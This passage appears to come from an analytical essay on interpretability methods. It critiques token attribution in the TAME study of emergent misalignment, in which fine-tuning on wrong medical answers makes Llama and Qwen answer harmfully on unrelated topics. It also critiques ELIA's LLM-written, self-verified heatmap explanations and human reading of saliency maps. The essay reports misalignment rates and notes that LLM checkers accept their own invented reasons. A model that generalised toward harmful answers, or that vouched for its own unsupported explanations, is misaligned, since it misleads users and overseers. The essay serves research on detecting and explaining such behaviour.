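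According to the paper's abstract, the improvement comes from less copying of majority tokens. The rates in the last two columns of the table are almost identical, but they come from relevant captions, where following the majority is usually right, so they don't refute this explanation. Counting majority tokens from random captions before and after the new training would test it properly.

### Shares, rarity and masking in TAME

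Base rates can also mislead if they omit a factor that affects the scores. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, controlled for one such factor and then intervened on the highest-scoring tokens. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They scored tokens in the training responses, not in the prompts. Each token's score is how much its log-probability rose after the original model was trained on 7,049 medical questions with wrong answers.

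Masud and Parvez used word lists to sort 409,330 response tokens into classes. Among the highest-scoring 1 per cent of tokens in a Llama model, words of assurance and generality, such as "completely", "safe" and "usually", accounted for 12.9 per cent of the attribution. They made up 5.3 per cent of the text, so they were over-represented by a factor of 2.4. Medical words accounted for 0.44 per cent of the attribution, though they made up 2.9 per cent of the text. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, with words of assurance over-represented by a factor of 2.6.

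These factors could still reflect how predictable the words were. A token with an initial probability of 0.90 can gain at most 0.11 nats, while one that starts at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Less predictable words can therefore score higher, whatever they mean. Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five equal groups by their probability in the original model and repeated the comparison within each group.

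| Over-representation of assurance words | Most predictable fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least predictable fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Most of the effect remains in Llama, but in Qwen the median falls to 1.10, so most of the original factor of 2.6 came from the words being less predictable. Reporting only the overall shares would have made the result look clear for both models.

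To test whether high-scoring tokens cause the misalignment, the researchers trained new, smaller models on the same text. In one version, the 40 per cent of response tokens with the highest scores stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. Another version did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. Each model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

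| Tokens left out of training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The random version rules out the possibility that training on fewer tokens was enough to prevent misalignment. But it does not match the highest-scoring tokens for predictability. The model tends to predict those tokens badly, so leaving them out removes more of what it could learn. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this and propose a random selection matched for predictability. They also trained each version only once.

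The experiment supports the ranking of tokens much more than it supports the class label. Words of assurance make up 5.3 per cent of the tokens, so even if all of them were among the excluded 40 per cent, they would account for only about 13 per cent of the exclusions. The misalignment could have come from the other excluded tokens. The word list also includes "not", "should", "healthy" and "mild", which belong in sound medical advice too, so a word's presence on the list doesn't show that its certainty was unwarranted. A direct test of the label would compare excluding only the listed words with excluding the same number of equally predictable words from outside the list.

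A test of copying in SmallCap would be simpler because it needs no new training. A tester could replace "elephant" with "giraffe" in all the retrieved captions and keep the photograph, which shows neither animal. If the model writes "giraffe", the word must have come from the captions. Masking "elephant" would be less informative, because the model might stop writing the word even if the captions had only made it more likely to mention animals. The tester should also measure how often the model writes "giraffe" for the same photographs when no caption contains the word, and subtract that rate.

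## Turning a heatmap into a written explanation: ELIA

A written explanation interprets an entire score table in several sentences, so it has more room to go beyond the scores than a class label such as "copying", which interprets a group of scores in a word or two. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) describe ELIA (Explainable Language Interpretability Analysis), a web application that writes such explanations automatically. They built it for people who aren't trained to read the output of interpretability tools. A single short text on its attribution page can contain averages, peaks, the strongest token pairs and labels.

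### From the score table to a text

The attribution page works in five steps:

1. OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, continues the user's prompt.
2. Inseq computes a score table with one of three methods: plain gradients (which ELIA calls "Saliency"), Integrated Gradients or occlusion.
3. ELIA calculates the mean and peak score of each token and finds the token pairs with the highest scores. From these statistics, fixed rules produce a short summary that names the most influential input tokens and the most affected output tokens.
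4. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can process images as well as text, receives the summary and a picture of the heatmap and writes the explanation.
5. A checker compares the claims in the explanation with the scores.

Using several statistics makes it less likely that the summary misses something important. A long continuation can dilute a strong link in the mean, but the link still shows in the peak. The explanation can't recover information that the table lacks, though. If ELIA keeps Inseq's defaults, for instance, its gradient scores have no sign, so Qwen can't infer from them whether a token made the output more or less likely.

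### An explanation about the capital of France

The paper's appendix prints the claims from one explanation, which concerns the capital of France. The explanation gives most of the credit to three tokens:

| Input token | Mean score | Peak score | Role according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "." | 0.17 | 0.32 | Guided the next full stop and the start of a new sentence |
| "The" | 0.16 | 0.23 | Set a formal tone and introduced the subject |
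| "of" | 0.15 | 0.27 | Connected "capital" to "France" |

The explanation discusses the tokens in the order of their means. By peak score, "of" would come before "The".

ELIA labels the two full stops ". (1)" and ". (2)", so it avoids merging repeated tokens. But the checker prints "The" as "the". If it also looks up scores by lower-case names, it could mix up the scores for "The" and "the" in a text that contains both.

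In the main text, Eidt and Feldhus report that "France" has the highest saliency score for the prompt "The capital of France is". This may not contradict the example in the appendix, because the appendix doesn't name the attribution method or the prompt behind that example. The main text also doesn't specify whether "France" has the highest mean, the highest peak or the highest score for "Paris" alone.

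The prompts may well differ, because the explanation in the appendix mentions a full stop at the end of the prompt and "The capital of France is" has none. If the prompt was "The capital of France is Paris.", the explanation wrongly says that the model generated the answer "Paris". Some other prompt could end in a full stop and still have led the model to generate "Paris".

Alternatively, the prompt may have been the same and OLMo-2 may have continued it with "Paris. It". The model would then have generated the first full stop, and the scores for that full stop would come from a row for the generated prefix. In that case, the explanation wrongly described an output token as part of the prompt, and the checker did not flag the error. The difference matters to a user who wants to change the output, because they can delete a full stop from the prompt but not one that the model has yet to generate.

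If the prompt began with "The", the token may have a high mean because it was an attention sink, as the first token often is in OLMo models. The high mean may then have little to do with a formal tone.

### What "verified" means

To check the explanation it wrote, Qwen first lists the factual claims in it. A program then compares the quantitative claims with the data, and Qwen judges whether the more abstract claims are plausible given the data. ELIA shows the user each claim with its status and the evidence for it.

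Eidt and Feldhus recognise that a model checking its own text may simply accept what it wrote. To reduce this risk, they check claims with the program wherever possible and give Qwen strict rules for the rest, including a fixed list of synonyms. They also set the temperature to zero and fix the random seed to make the verdicts repeatable. The verdicts can still be wrong, but other people can reproduce an error and find its cause.

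In the printed example, the checker accepted all seven claims. Most of the evidence consists of threshold tests. A token counts as a hotspot if its peak is above 0.16. A mean counts as "high" above 0.12 and "significant" above 0.08.

These thresholds are close to fixed fractions of the highest scores. The highest peak is 0.32, and half of that is 0.16. The highest mean is 0.17, and the two thresholds for means are roughly 70 and 50 per cent of it. If ELIA sets its thresholds this way, the token with the highest score will always pass, however small that score, and every token would count as significant if all the scores in a table were nearly equal.

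The tests also say little about links between tokens. One claim gives a score of 0.28 for the link between the first and second full stops. The printed evidence lists a peak of 0.32 for the first full stop and a peak of 0.28 for the second, but not the score of the pair. The claim may be correct, since ELIA had already identified the strongest pairs. But two high peaks do not imply a strong link, as these invented scores show:

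| Invented scores | Output "Paris" | Output "It" |
|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "." | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Suppose an explanation contained the claim that "France" and "It" are strongly linked. The peak for "France" is 0.30 and the peak for "It" is 0.32, so both tokens pass the 0.16 threshold, but the pair's score is only 0.02. A checker that does only what the printed evidence indicates would verify this false claim. Looking up the pair's cell in the heatmap would expose the error.

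Another claim has even less support. According to the explanation, "of" had considerable influence, "especially in connecting the phrase 'capital' to 'France'", and so helped the model to generate "Paris". The evidence is that the mean score of "of" is 0.15, above 0.08. This supports the claim that "of" was influential, but not that it connected the two words, because the table only scores links between input and output tokens, not between words in the prompt.

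Qwen's own verdicts can be weaker still. One claim was that the model focused heavily on the three tokens and that they had a pivotal role. Qwen rated this plausible because the tokens contribute to the grammar and coherence of the sentence. That is true of almost any token, so this reason would not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

ELIA's circuit page traces how information passes through the model, and its checker has a similar problem. It accepted the claim that high activations suggest strong confidence in the output, on the grounds that late layers generally combine information to produce the output. The probability of the output token is easy to measure and would have been much better evidence.

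### The verification rates

The checker accepted 181 of 204 claims about attribution, or 89 per cent.

| Attribution method | Verified claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Occlusion | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |

These rates do not show that Integrated Gradients leads to better explanations. Its lead over Saliency is five percentage points on fewer than 70 claims each, which could easily be due to chance. Several claims also come from the same text. If a typical explanation contains seven claims, as the printed example does, each row covers only about ten explanations.

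The checker does find errors, as its 23 rejected claims show. It accepted a higher share of claims on ELIA's other two pages, about 97 per cent for function vectors (which represent the kind of task a prompt sets) and 96 per cent for circuits. Eidt and Feldhus write that the circuit explanations had uniformly perfect scores, but their table lists 11 rejected circuit claims.

Qwen also produces the list of claims, so the rate's denominator depends on it too. A false statement that Qwen leaves off the list cannot lower the rate, and neither can an important token that the explanation never mentions. The most useful addition would be for people to list the claims in a sample of explanations and check them against the full score table. This would show how many errors the checker misses and how many correct claims it rejects.

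### Agreement with the scores and truth about the model

An explanation can match the score table perfectly and still be wrong about the model. The word "of" in the example allows for at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Of" has a mean score of 0.15 | The score table |
| "Of" made "Paris" more likely | The probability of "Paris" with and without "of" |
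| "Of" connected "capital" to "France" | An experiment on the model's internal states |

ELIA's checker is suited to the first claim. The second is causal and requires a removal test. If ELIA used occlusion, the table's cell for "of" and "Paris" would already contain the result of that test. The mean for "of" would not be enough, because it also includes the scores for the other output tokens. If ELIA used a gradient method, the user would have to cover "of" and run the model again.

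The third claim is about a mechanism, so even a large effect in the removal test would not establish it. Removing "of" leaves "The capital France is", an unusual string, and the probability of "Paris" might fall for that reason alone. Activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run of a model into another, would be a better test. They could run the model on "The population of France is", copy its state at "of" into the run on "The capital of France is", and measure the probability of "Paris". If "of" carries information about "capital" to later tokens, the probability should fall.

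The ELIA paper reports a similar experiment for its circuits. Eidt and Feldhus switched off the features and paths their circuit analysis identified, and the output probability changed substantially more than when they switched off random ones. One could test the attribution page in a similar way by covering the tokens an explanation names and comparing the effect with that of covering the same number of random tokens.

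The checker cannot detect bad scores because it uses the same statistics as the summary. If someone shuffled the score table before step 3, ELIA would summarise the shuffled scores, Qwen would generate an explanation for them, and the checker would compare the resulting claims with the shuffled table. The verification rate would probably stay about the same, even though the explanation would contain no information about what the model relied on.

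The attribution page also has a feature called "Influence Tracing", which searches OLMo's training data for documents similar to the prompt. Here too, the name suggests more than the method can establish, because the search measures only similarity and a similar document may not have influenced the model.

### What GPT-3.5 did with the same task

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) had already separated the same two questions in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, a study of written explanations of attribution scores. They call a text "explainer-faithful" if it reports the scores correctly, and treat whether the scores are faithful to the model as a separate question.

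The researchers explained the decisions of BERT classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. GPT-3.5 received each text with an Integrated Gradients score after every word, such as "girl (−0.31)", and wrote a brief explanation. For comparison, the researchers also used heatmaps and a program that inserted high-scoring words into fixed sentence templates.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the explanations and tried to guess the classifier's decision. They then rated each explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

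| Explanation | Correct guesses, reviews | Helpfulness, reviews | Correct guesses, news | Helpfulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
| Templates | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

Participants rated GPT-3.5's texts highest in both tasks. On the news articles, however, people who read these texts were slightly worse at guessing the model's output than people who saw a heatmap or a template. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps readers predict what the model will do.

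The texts also contained errors. GPT-3.5 did not report numerical information reliably, and in one case it named two of the lowest-scoring words, "group" and "growth", as important. It misinterpreted negative scores in more than a quarter of the film reviews, partly because "negative" can describe either a score or a sentiment. In another review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

The texts were helpful partly because they drew on GPT-3.5's own knowledge. When the classifier had mislabelled a film review, the text cast doubt on the label in 55 per cent of cases, although GPT-3.5 had not been instructed to do this. These doubts can help a reader judge whether the classifier was right, but they give no information about why it made its decision.

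Feldhus and colleagues also trained a second language model to predict the classifier's decision from the explanation alone. On the news articles, it was right 92 per cent of the time with templates, 93 per cent with a plain list of the five highest-scoring tokens, and 69 per cent with GPT-3.5's texts. The templates and the list follow the scores' ranking more closely, while GPT-3.5 tended to skip high-scoring tokens that seemed unintuitive, such as function words.

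ELIA deals with several of these problems. It gives Qwen a summary of the relevant statistics, so Qwen does not have to find the highest values among hundreds of numbers, and its checker can reject a misreported score. In the printed example, the scores in the text match the evidence, and the explanation covers both the full stop and "of". However, Qwen still invents reasons. GPT-3.5 might have left out "of" because it seemed unimportant, whereas Qwen included it and made up a role for it.

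"Coverage", a measure from the earlier study, could be a useful addition to ELIA. It is the sum of the magnitudes of the scores of the tokens that a text mentions, divided by the total for all tokens. If the example used Inseq's default shares, the mean scores of its three tokens add up to at most 48 per cent of the credit, and the reader would know from the coverage that more than half belongs to other tokens.

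### How readers interpret highlighted words

A correct heatmap can also mislead, because readers sometimes misread the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by giving words random scores. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from customer reviews, with the words coloured in shades of red, and rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model.

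The colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But other factors also mattered:

- Ratings rose with the length of a word up to about eight characters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- Words with a strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what they themselves would find important.
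- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

One participant saw a full stop coloured red and gave it only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. The same reader would probably have discounted the full stop in ELIA's example if it had appeared only in a heatmap. ELIA's text gives a reason for its importance, namely that the model needed to start a new sentence. Such a reason can persuade readers to accept a surprising score whether or not the score is correct, since Qwen would supply a reason in either case.

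Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again when they repeated the study with German sentences and with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Showing the scores as bar charts removed this effect, and correcting the colours with a statistical model of people's ratings reduced the change over time.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, the effect of the word on the left depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. In a phrase such as "New York", a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, but a strongly coloured word made an unrelated word after it seem less important. The pattern changed somewhat with SHAP scores, and word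 length again affected the ratings.

Written explanations avoid some of these visual effects because the size of a coloured box no longer matters, but their wording introduces others. ELIA's example describes a token with a mean of 0.17 as "critical" and says that one with a mean of 0.16 "played a significant part". A reader could easily infer a larger difference than 0.01. Researchers could measure this effect by adapting the method of Schuff and colleagues. They would give Qwen random scores, have it write explanations, and ask readers how important each token was.

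### ELIA's study of 18 students

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. In sessions of about an hour, the students used all three of ELIA's pages, rated them on five-point scales and answered three multiple-choice questions about each.

They answered nearly all the questions correctly. Novices averaged 95 per cent, students with intermediate experience 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The attribution heatmap's median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study, and in interviews students described heatmaps as confusing. The other two pages received significantly better ratings.

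Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and correct answers (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), and they take this as a sign that the system lowered barriers for beginners. In the abstract of the published conference version, they claim more strongly that the explanations "successfully bridged the knowledge gap for non-experts". The evidence is too weak to support that claim. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real one. Novices also got only about half a question out of nine wrong on average, which left little room for experts to do better.

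It is also unclear how much the written explanations helped, because the reported results do not compare students who read them with students who had only the visualisations, and many students relied on the person running the session for context. The questions tested whether students understood what ELIA showed them, so a student who answered that the full stop had the highest score would be marked correct even if the model barely depended on that token.

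The case for a tool like ELIA is still strong. If computer science students find a heatmap confusing, developers, policymakers and specialists in other fields are unlikely to get much from a raw score table. ELIA works in English and German, lets users explore the data behind a text, and prints the evidence next to each claim. Without that evidence, a reader could not tell that the claim about "of" rests on a single average.

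The simplest improvement would be more specific verdicts. ELIA could mark the mean of 0.15 as "matches the scores" and the connection between "capital" and "France" as "not tested". It could also offer a button that covers "of", runs the model again and shows the new probability of "Paris".
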